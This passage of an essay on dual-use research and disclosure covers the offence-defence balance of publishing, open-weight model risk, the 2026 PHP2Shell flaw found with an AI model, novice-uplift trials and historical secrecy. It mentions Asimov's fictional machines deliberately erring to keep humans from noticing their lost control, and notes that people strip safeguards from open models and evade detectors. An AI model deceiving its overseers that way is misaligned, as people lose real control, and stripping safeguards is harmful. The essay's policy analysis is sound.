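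The AI panel recommended nothing so strong. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the chairs' interim report, describes overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the panel favoured careful study but saw no great urgency, and that warnings from outside the field seemed alarmist. Five years later, he writes, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

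This is an awkward precedent for the view that researchers should study a danger and respond accordingly, because capable people did study it and many in their field soon thought differently. One remedy is to repeat the study regularly. The One Hundred Year Study on AI, which Horvitz co-founded at Stanford University, is supposed to organise a new study every five years for a century or more, and it published its first report in 2016. Horvitz also mentioned the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that people from industry, academia and civil society formed to recommend best practices.

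Repeated studies can correct a mistaken forecast if the danger grows slowly enough. None of these bodies, as Horvitz describes them, had the power to stop a project or hold back a paper, and the editorial does not discuss either option. Most of the editorial's technical proposals, with security the main exception, are better suited to dealing with systems that go wrong by accident than with the criminals on Horvitz's list.

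### Testing the argument

Neither man set out his case step by step, but it amounts to roughly this:

1. Any technological advance can be dangerous, including those that people could not do without.
2. People therefore cannot escape danger by refusing to learn, unless they are willing to give up a great deal.
3. People can build reliable safeguards only against dangers they understand.
4. So they should respond to dangerous knowledge by learning to handle it.

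This argument is a convincing reply to people who would rather not know. A hospital cannot correct a biased program until it learns of the bias. The scientists who tested Castle Bravo were in danger because they knew too little about lithium. People can sometimes protect themselves from things they don't understand, as ports did when they quarantined ships long before anyone knew about bacteria, but such precautions are crude and expensive. Asimov was also right that nobody can live by a rule of avoiding every dangerous idea.

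The argument is harder to apply to a particular project, because ignorance can be a terrible general policy and still be the best choice about one question. Even if safeguards require understanding, understanding may not produce a safeguard, or may not produce it in time. In Asimov's example of a dangerous tool, a power saw occasionally cuts off a limb, and its makers respond by adding safety devices. Adding safeguards only after someone has been hurt is tolerable with saws, but not with a pathogen that spreads around the world.

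Some dangers have no known safeguard. The people whom Kosinski and Wang's program could expose as gay cannot change their faces, and most cannot remove every photograph of themselves from the internet. Further study might make the program more accurate without making anyone safer.

Another difficulty is that research can create the danger it is meant to examine. Asimov wrote of refusing "to look at danger", as though the danger were there whether or not anyone looked. This is true of a flaw in software that millions of people already use, but not of a toxin that nobody has designed yet. Many dual-use projects examine existing dangers and also risk creating new ones. Horvitz's work on toxins, for example, exposed an existing weakness in DNA screening but also produced new sequences.

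Safeguards against accidents may do little to stop deliberate misuse. Suppose a project would produce 10 units of benefit, but also 8 units of harm from accidents and 12 from misuse. A safeguard that prevents 90% of the accidents and 10% of the misuse leaves 0.8 + 10.8 = 11.6 units of harm, so the project still does more harm than good. If the safeguard prevented half of the misuse instead of 10%, the remaining harm would be 6.8, and the project would be worth doing. Reporting only the 90% reduction in accidents would therefore be accurate but very misleading about the project's safety.

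### What "wisdom" would have to mean

Joy thought it wise to relinquish whole fields of research and his critics thought it foolish, so appealing to wisdom cannot settle their dispute. Horvitz's "curiosity, care, and collaboration" has the same weakness, since curiosity and care can lead to opposite decisions about the same experiment. Asimov himself doubted that society had enough wisdom. Meigen School's *25 Isaac Asimov Quotes on Science, Knowledge, and the Future of Humanity* quotes his 1988 lament that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom". If he was right, a policy of learning everything and relying on wisdom to handle it will run into trouble more often as science speeds up.

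Wisdom can guide a decision only if it includes questions that a research team could fail to answer. What harm do they expect, and from whom? Which safeguard would prevent it, and has anyone tried hard to defeat that safeguard? Will the safeguard be ready before the result gets out? What finding would make them stop? A team that can say only that society will adapt has not yet learned to handle the danger. Horvitz's team could give a reasonable answer about safeguards for their protein-design study, because the companies that screen DNA orders could update their software.

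Asimov's stories show why somebody should try to defeat the safeguard. The Laws fail constantly, and in several ways. In one story collected by Clarke, a person tells a robot to pull a bar "firmly", and the robot, much stronger than a human, bends it and wrecks the controls. In "Runaround", a weakly worded order sends a robot towards a danger that it has an unusually strong drive to avoid, and it circles at the distance where the order and the drive balance. In another story, the machines that run the world's economy make small mistakes on purpose to make people feel they are still needed. The machines cause no obvious injury, but people have lost control without noticing.

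Those are failures of design, but failures that people cause deliberately are more relevant to dual-use research. In "Little Lost Robot", officials order robots without the half of the First Law that requires them to protect people, because the robots keep interrupting work that exposes humans to mild radiation. Such a robot could kill someone by dropping a weight it knew it could catch, then deciding not to catch it. The inhabitants of the planet Solaria teach their robots that only people with a Solarian accent are human. In *The Naked Sun*, the detective realises that a murderer could divide a killing among several robots, giving each a task that looked harmless. In each case, people get around the First Law by changing how much of it a robot contains, what the robot counts as human, or what the robot knows.

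Fiction is poor evidence about how often safeguards fail. Asimov needed plots, and he was grateful that the Laws were ambiguous enough to provide them. But the failures in his stories resemble the ways people get round real rules, and he found them by imagining intelligent opponents. Clarke concludes that the Laws are appealing but hard to apply, and that anyone who built such robots would need a way to check that the safeguards were present and that nobody had tampered with them.

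### How a defender can reply

A defender of Asimov can accept all these failures and argue that they support him. Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Asimov, Isaac* describes the early stories as a series of conundrums to be solved, and people usually do solve them. In "Runaround", an engineer breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger, so that the First Law overrides everything else and the robot rescues him. He could not have done that without understanding the Laws. This reply works when people survive the failure and have time to work out what happened, as Asimov's engineers generally did.

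The defender can also argue that people rarely stay ignorant for long. In *What Is Science?*, Asimov retells the story of Pandora, who opens the forbidden box "quickly and naturally enough", to show that people satisfy their curiosity even when they expect punishment. In 1988 he wrote that it was understandable but useless to wish people still lived in "the ignorance of 1900", before they knew nuclear energy existed.

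With the weak safeguard in the figures above, going ahead produces a net loss of 1.6. If the team gives up the project, people who want to misuse the result may still develop it, causing the full harm of 12 and no benefit. Giving up has the smaller expected loss only if the chance of this is below about 13%. A defender of going ahead therefore needs evidence that others would develop the result, and Asimov's remark about nuclear energy provides none, because it concerns something that people had already discovered.

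The best reply is that learning to handle a danger can include deciding not to publish. Asimov's passage is about what people should learn, and it does not require them to tell everybody. Researchers who find a way to evade a safeguard, warn the people who can repair it and keep the details from everyone else are using what they learned rather than choosing ignorance. On this reading, wisdom includes the skill of withholding, and Asimov's position is much closer to that of people who favour secrecy.

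Asimov might not have been comfortable with this reply. In the chapter that contains his aphorism, he treats open communication as essential to science, and writes that nobody now counts a finding as a discovery "if it is kept secret". He tells how Niccolò Tartaglia hid his method for solving cubic equations until Geronimo Cardano obtained it under a promise of confidentiality and published it. Asimov condemns the broken promise but thinks the method had to come out. Publishing a way to solve equations harms nobody, so the example doesn't show what he would have said about a toxin. But he also writes that a finding is not considered valid until another investigator has repeated it, and this applies to dangerous research too, because a team that withholds its methods makes its mistakes harder to discover.

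Asimov used this problem in the plot of *The Robots of Dawn*, published in the same year as the robot essay. In the novel, a roboticist refuses to share the theory behind his most advanced robots. When one of them suffers a fatal mental collapse, he is the only suspect because only he could have caused it. His secrecy had kept others from learning how to sabotage the robots, but it also meant that no independent expert could explain what had happened.

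Forgoing research is harder to fit into Asimov's principle. If wisdom can also mean never doing the work, the principle rules nothing out, and even Joy could have accepted it. To give it content, a defender has to treat it as a presumption in favour of learning that strong evidence about a particular project can overturn. Opponents of a project would then have to explain why no safeguard could be ready in time, and its supporters would have to name the safeguard they are relying on.

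## Open publication, and whether it helps attackers or defenders more

Asimov's principle is that people should learn about dangerous things, but it doesn't specify whom they should tell. Supporters of open publication would usually tell everyone. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, contains both this view and its opposite. It includes a principle that AI research should remain "open and accessible to all", and another that access should be restricted when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety.

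### The case for openness

When anyone can download an AI model's weights, outsiders can find its mistakes. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that outside scrutiny of digital technology, including by the people it harms most, has often exposed problems that developers missed. Some research needs the weights themselves, such as work on how a model arrives at its answers, and some needs a model without its maker's safety filters. For example, one team wanted to simulate human behaviour, including abusive speech that most closed models would have suppressed. Companies also regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that relied on them.

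Open publication also helps defenders. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a security team can run an open model on its own computers, adapt it to its own systems, and use it to search for flaws or respond to a break-in without depending on a few providers. Restrictions can hinder defensive work. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes asking AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, so Turner checked the review by hand.

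Secrecy also concentrates power, as Whittlestone and Ovadya feared. The company behind a closed model alone decides what the model may do, while people who have an open model's weights can set different limits. Few organisations can afford to build a substitute. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars.

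Openness is only a partial remedy. Kapoor and colleagues concede that it does little about the concentrated market for AI chips, and that many kinds of research need the training data as well as the weights. Tse and colleagues warn that if many applications rely on the same few open models, a flaw in one model spreads to every application that uses it, and the developer cannot make anyone install the corrected version.

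The remaining argument is that secrecy often keeps knowledge from defenders but not from attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) summarises a version of it by the legal scholar Peter Swire. Flaws in software are hard to hide, and outside programmers who learn of them can help fix them. An army gets no such help from publishing the location of its landmines, because it has little to learn from outsiders. The argument is therefore strong for some kinds of knowledge and weak for others.

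### How much danger a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues propose judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with closed models, web searches and other existing tools. An analyst works through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
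4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies had not shown the added danger of open models, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not show open models are safe.

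"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models," published in February 2024, included two trial analyses of marginal risk. It judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users had already adapted open image models to produce pictures of particular people, the models could run on a phone, and plausible defences looked difficult. It judged the risk low for automated searches for software flaws, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance. By 2026, AI models were finding critical flaws in software that runs much of the web, so the software analysis needs doing again.

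Assessing only the marginal risk of each release can miss a cumulative increase, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each one adds 10% to the existing risk, each increase looks tolerable, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times its starting level. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each release.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the extra risk of open models over closed ones as still unclear. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the research organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, say that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. The report's statement covers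 only models that are "not capable enough to be dangerous", but Tse and colleagues' framework is about the most capable open models, which are the least certain to meet that condition.

Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and testing what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after removing its safeguards. They also think the acceptable level depends on the society that receives the model. Openness can strengthen defences, but it lowers the overall risk only if those defences spread faster than attackers gain access to better models.

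### Weighing a disclosure

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing any given piece of research would do more to help people who want to cause harm or people who want to prevent it. They call this the offence-defence balance of knowledge. They set aside the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a finding that makes the world slightly less secure might still be worth publishing.

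Their analysis starts with *counterfactual possession*, the chance that attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, either by discovering it themselves or by hearing of it from other attackers. If that chance is high, publishing does little extra harm.

Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders also depends on how well attackers can absorb and apply the research. They would have to read the paper and understand it, and they might still have to find money, equipment and expertise. They may also be able to use defensive work for attacks, for instance by studying a detector to learn how to evade it.

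Defenders need the same analysis. A warning about one hidden flaw among many can be very valuable to them, but a warning about the single obvious way to misuse a technology is redundant. Three further factors affect only the defence:

- how many more people will look for a fix once they know about the problem
- whether an effective fix exists
- how much it costs to spread the fix to everyone who needs it

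A failure at any of these points can cancel the defensive benefit, since a perfect fix that nobody installs protects nobody.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the last two factors. Suppose a few attackers know of a secret flaw in a program and use it for 10 attacks a month. If someone publishes the flaw along with a patch, many more attackers learn of it and carry out 100 attacks in the first month, while users are still updating. After that, they can use the flaw only against users who have not installed the patch.

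| Situation | Attacks in the first month | Attacks in each of the next 23 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw stays secret | 10 | 10 | 240 |
| Published, and 95% of users patch | 100 | 5 | 215 |
| Published, and 90% of users patch | 100 | 10 | 330 |
| Published, but no patch is possible | 100 | 100 | 2,400 |

Publication is slightly better than secrecy at 95% and clearly worse at 90%, and it breaks even at about 94%. When no patch is possible, publishing leads to ten times as many attacks.

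What attackers already know matters as much. If they were secretly carrying out 30 attacks a month, keeping the flaw secret would allow 720 attacks over the two years, and publication would be better if more than about 73% of users patched. If no attacker knew of the flaw or would ever find it on their own, publishing would be a mistake no matter how many users patched. Early patching also helps. If half of all users received the patch before attackers learned of the flaw, there would be 50 attacks in the first month, and the total with 95% of users patching would fall from 215 to 165. This is the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure, in which the people who can fix a weakness hear about it before the public does.

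### Which attackers benefit, and what the whole field should do

Publication most helps attackers who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. They fall between a capable intelligence service, which may not need a published paper, and an incompetent criminal, who cannot use one. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

Publication helps attackers who could not have made a discovery themselves but can use it once it is published. The range of attackers it helps depends on what the researchers release. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, even very capable attackers benefit. If the release includes working attack code, so do "script kiddies", novices who run programs they could not have written. Different parts of an AI paper may help different attackers. Its central insight helps strong attackers most,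 its code helps weaker ones, and its model weights help anyone who could not afford to train the model.

Attackers also help each other. A professional team can strip the safeguards from an open model and release the altered version. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users can then download it. So a release that at first helps only experts may later help novices too.

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this when deciding whether to publish and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

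If five laboratories have the same dangerous result, the first publication might do 100 units of harm and later ones none, while each laboratory that publishes gains 5 units of credit. A laboratory that expects the others to publish gains 5 units by publishing too and prevents no harm by withholding the result. If all five reason this way, they gain 25 units of credit and cause 100 units of harm, so publishing is plainly wrong as a policy for the whole field. This is also why the analysis counts attackers' own discoveries but not other researchers' publications, because researchers might agree on a norm against publishing and attackers will not.

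The rule is less convincing for a laboratory that knows a rival is about to publish anyway, because staying silent would protect nobody and might keep a useful warning from defenders. That laboratory has good reason to estimate the chance that somebody else will publish, as in the earlier calculation about waiting. The question about the whole field is better suited to journals, conferences and funders, whose decisions apply to many researchers at once.

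Shevlane and Dafoe also advise judging a line of research as a whole, because a single result may look harmless due to a weakness that later work removes. For example, critics had thought the text generator GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, and later work removed that limitation.

### Software, locks, pathogens and AI

Computer security has a strong tradition of disclosure, and AI researchers have borrowed many of its arguments. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that those arguments depend on features of software that other fields lack.

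| Subject of the research | What a fix requires | How the fix spreads | Whom publication tends to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | A patch, often ready within weeks | Automatic updates, or one change to a website | Defenders, once there is a patch |
| Weakness in master-keyed locks | Giving up master keys | By hand, building by building | Attackers, while the old locks remain |
| How to make a new pathogen | A vaccine or treatment, which may not exist | By treating or vaccinating people | Attackers, unless a treatment can follow fairly soon |
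| AI that imitates people | Often a change in social habits | Slowly, and at a cost to honest people | Often attackers |

Software flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers may well find them without help. In 2003, the security researcher Matt Blaze showed publicly that anyone with an ordinary key to a building could derive its master key. Blaze came from computer security, where publishing such a result was normal. Locksmiths called publishing it irresponsible, which makes sense given how long it takes to replace locks around the world.

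Some knowledge helps attackers but hardly helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a blueprint for a uranium enrichment centrifuge, which is useful for making a bomb but not for building a bunker. Research on making pathogens can be similar, since some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and knowing how to make one may not make it easier to develop a vaccine.

Their main example from AI is a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody can change quickly. Telling the public to be suspicious may also make people stop believing true information.

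Detection software might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to learn how to detect such articles. When they threw out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they trained the detector on many new examples. Even an accurate detector can be impractical. Catching fake voices on the telephone might require monitoring everyone's calls, and the software would sometimes flag ordinary conversations.

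Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their conclusion is strengthened by the fact that large technology companies employ many AI researchers and would often discover a defensive insight themselves, so they gain less from reading about it. But most of the examples concern machines that imitate people. An AI system that searches programs for flaws produces knowledge about software vulnerabilities, so the older arguments for disclosure should still apply if patches arrive in time.

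### The PHP flaws of October 2026

That condition was hard to meet in October 2026 for PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Calif worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in early August and found a way to take over machines that run PHP. A small group then prepared the repair in secret for about ten weeks. They had to change around 200 files and write more than 10,000 lines of code, far more than the quick patch Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind.

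The flaws became public just before the fix was ready. On Tuesday 20 October, their reference numbers appeared on forums with the maximum severity score of 10, although the real score was 9.2. Calif then accidentally published a video of its working attack. On Wednesday morning another company, Chainguard, released software containing the fix, and an expert could work out the flaws by comparing it with the old version. PHP's security team issued its official updates the same day.

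Some attackers had started earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the reference numbers leaked, and reports mass activity soon after the patches came out. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies recorded attempts before the patches were released. Those attackers had either found the flaws themselves or heard about them early, and permanent secrecy would have failed in either case.

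Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years. This complicates OpenAI's statement, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. On Pearlman's account, AI's contribution was to turn a bug that had seemed too hard to exploit into a working attack. The case also shows why Shevlane and Dafoe list resources separately from knowledge. The maintainers knew about the bug, but the large repair came only after Calif had shown what an attacker could do with it.

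*PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that AI tools helped researchers build working attacks and test the repairs, and that they may make unpatched servers easier to attack. These tools move both edges of the Goldilocks zone. They make publication less harmful because more attackers can discover flaws without reading about them, but also more harmful because more novices can turn a published patch into an attack. Whether disclosure becomes safer or more dangerous depends on which edge moves faster, and the PHP case alone cannot settle that.

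*PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide in response, and many organisations, including government agencies and news media, took their websites offline. Popular AI points out that they did so as a precaution, so the shutdowns are not evidence that anyone had hacked them.

In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. A mild outcome would not settle this, because it could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the shutdowns and patches worked. The long-term outcome depends on how many servers stay unpatched. Arghire found many servers running outdated versions of PHP, so the proportion that installed the fix may well be below the 94% in the example. Even so, secrecy gave defenders most of ten weeks to write a fix that they could hardly have finished in public. The case supports keeping a flaw secret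 while defenders write the fix, and preparing for the secret to come out early.

### Can novices use what they learn?

AI tools lowered the skill needed to exploit the PHP flaws. Researchers have tested whether AI also lowers the skill needed in biology, where a person with little training may be unable to use even a detailed published method. The tests measure *uplift*, meaning how much more someone can do with an AI model than with other available sources.

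Early results came mostly from benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a model's score does not show what a novice can achieve with its help. In 2025, Anthropic ran trials with people and found that AI help notably improved their performance on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Such trials were very small, though, with as few as eight to ten participants.

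*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger, computer-based trial. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI models. Another 47, with technical backgrounds, each worked either with or without the models, usually on a single programming task. Everyone could use the internet, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models were mostly from the first half of 2025.

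Participants did better with the models on seven of the eight benchmarks. Accuracy slightly more than tripled, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe participants with the models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On one virology test, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, above the 0.22 that experts scored without AI models and with only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

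The models made no measurable difference on the eighth benchmark, a long virology exercise in which every participant received the key published paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed most of the need for a model, since the hard part would have been finding the right literature. The result is shaky, because participants were missing part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help. If it holds up, it suggests that a good paper and a good model can partly replace each other, so an attacker who has one gains less from the other.

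The models' safeguards made little difference. Of the participants who used models, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble getting past them. Turner, who was trying to check a review, did have trouble with safeguards. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because the tasks were different and the models probably were too, but they show that safeguards can inconvenience a legitimate researcher without stopping a determined novice.

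Answering questions is still very different from doing laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, using a randomised trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

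Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

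Almost everyone had expected more people to finish. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial was too small to rule out an important effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

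The trial is therefore good evidence that models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but weak evidence that they gave no help, and weaker still about the much more capable models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. The trial may also have understated what a skilled user could achieve, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and beginners often cannot tell when an answer is wrong. Trained biologists can judge the answers and ask better questions, so they may gain more. But a real attacker would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do.

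Together, the two trials suggest that AI helped novices much more with knowledge than with practical skill. This matters for publication because someone who understands a paper may still be unable to carry out what it describes. Benchmarks mostly test knowledge. Epoch AI examined the biological risk evaluations of eight AI companies and found that models quickly reached the top scores on the public benchmarks, even those designed to capture practical skills, but that it was uncertain what this meant for actual risk. Turner's review is mainly about the same gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world danger. A high score is a reason to run a trial with people, but by itself it is poor evidence for restricting a model or a paper.

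Publishing the results of such trials is also a dual-use decision. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their paper could be an attention hazard because it advertises what novices can do with AI. They published because hiding the finding would have left governments and developers unprepared, and they left out any detail that could help someone cause harm. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors support publication here. Someone who wants to misuse a chatbot will think of trying one without reading the paper, but most people who decide on safeguards could not easily run the trial themselves.

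## How long withheld knowledge stays secret

A team that withholds a dangerous result hopes that defenders will be ready before anyone else finds or steals it. PHP's maintainers needed about ten weeks to prepare a defence, and the secret lasted for most of that time. Nuclear physicists in 1939 wanted to keep their results secret for far longer, but their agreement collapsed after about a month.

### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

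Szilard tried to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret almost from the start. He described it in a patent application in 1934 and later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it unpublished. At the time nobody knew of an element that would sustain such a reaction. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, and they published within weeks. Physicists everywhere could now ask whether each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms.

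On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and suggesting that physicists might have to stop publishing about it. Joliot-Curie's group published its first evidence of new neutrons in March anyway. Szilard and Enrico Fermi held back their papers on similar results while colleagues asked the French and British to do the same. The British were willing. Joliot-Curie replied in April that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already told the press about related work. The Americans then released their papers, and on 22 April the French group reported in *Nature* that each split produced about 3.5 neutrons. This was too high, but the true figure was still enough for a chain reaction.

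Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German government about the possible uses of fission. One refusal had been enough to end the agreement, as Bostrom's "unilateralist's curse" would predict, and nobody had gained from the month of silence.

Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. In 1940 the American physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journals to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. Szilard persuaded Fermi, who was reluctant, to withhold a measurement showing that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe also measured graphite, probably using impure samples, and found much higher absorption. The German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's result mattered, since the German army also thought purifying graphite would cost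 too much. But Fermi's paper would have alerted Bothe to his mistake.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a Soviet project. Spies later supplied much of the American design, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. The delay gave the Americans a military lead but did not protect them, because nobody had a defence against atomic bombs.

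### Mathematics discovered twice

A mathematical discovery requires no scarce material such as uranium, so anyone with the right idea can repeat it. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. In the system now known as public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key for locking messages and keeps another secret for unlocking them. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found another, which lets two people agree on a shared key. GCHQ classified all of this work.

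In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method equivalent to Williamson's. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks, now known as RSA. Outsiders took about six years to match Ellis, four to match Cocks and two to match Williamson, without any hint that GCHQ had succeeded. GCHQ made little use of its lead, partly because computers were too slow, and told the public only in December 1997, weeks after Ellis died.

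Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, stayed secret for longer. It recovers a key by comparing how a cipher scrambles slightly different messages. An IBM team discovered it in 1974 while designing what became the American Data Encryption Standard. IBM kept it secret after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990. IBM had built its cipher to resist the attack, so its users were protected throughout. Designers elsewhere did not know to guard against it, and some of their ciphers turned out to be weak.

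Few people outside intelligence agencies studied ciphers in the 1970s, which probably helps explain why these secrets lasted for years. Knowledge stays secret for less time when many people are able to look for it, and for even less time when its owner has published part of it.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the weights of the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news, reviews and comments. It released progressively larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, nearly nine months after the announcement. OpenAI called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe trace the term "responsible disclosure" to computer security.

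Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full model in August, about six months after the announcement. They used roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile. Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often delay publication for only about a month.

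They worked from OpenAI's paper, which described what to build and roughly how, so theirs was not an independent discovery. OpenAI had withheld only the product of an expensive computation, which could stay secret only until somebody else paid for a similar one. Gokaslan's comparison with software also leaves out an important difference. A delay in disclosing a software flaw can end when a patch is ready, but no patch could make the public immune to fluent fake text.

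OpenAI used the time to work with outside researchers. Some tested how believable people found the model's writing, and others examined whether extremists could adapt the model for propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but thought the detector too unreliable to use alone. In November it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", while accepting that it could not be aware of every threat.

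That report does not show whether the delay prevented anything. The model may never have been very dangerous, or the people who might have misused it may have lost interest while they waited. The Brown students' version is a small test, because anyone could download it for about eleven weeks before OpenAI released its own. If propagandists had lacked only a capable text generator, some sign of misuse might have appeared in that time. The delay gave other developers a precedent for assessing a model before releasing it, though they drew different lessons from it. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said they were dangerous and that this was a reason for more openness.

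### The lattice papers

By 2026 AI models were finding weaknesses in cryptography themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the announcement with them, and they withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack became public. A delay of several weeks was enough because nobody yet depended on HAWK, so the designers only had to check the mathematics and withdraw it.

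In November Anthropic had results about something more important, lattice-based cryptography. A large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, would break RSA and most other public-key systems in use. The American standards agency, NIST, therefore released replacements in 2024, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 16 November Anthropic privately shared its findings with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. It published four papers on 30 November, and the panel issued its assessment the same day.

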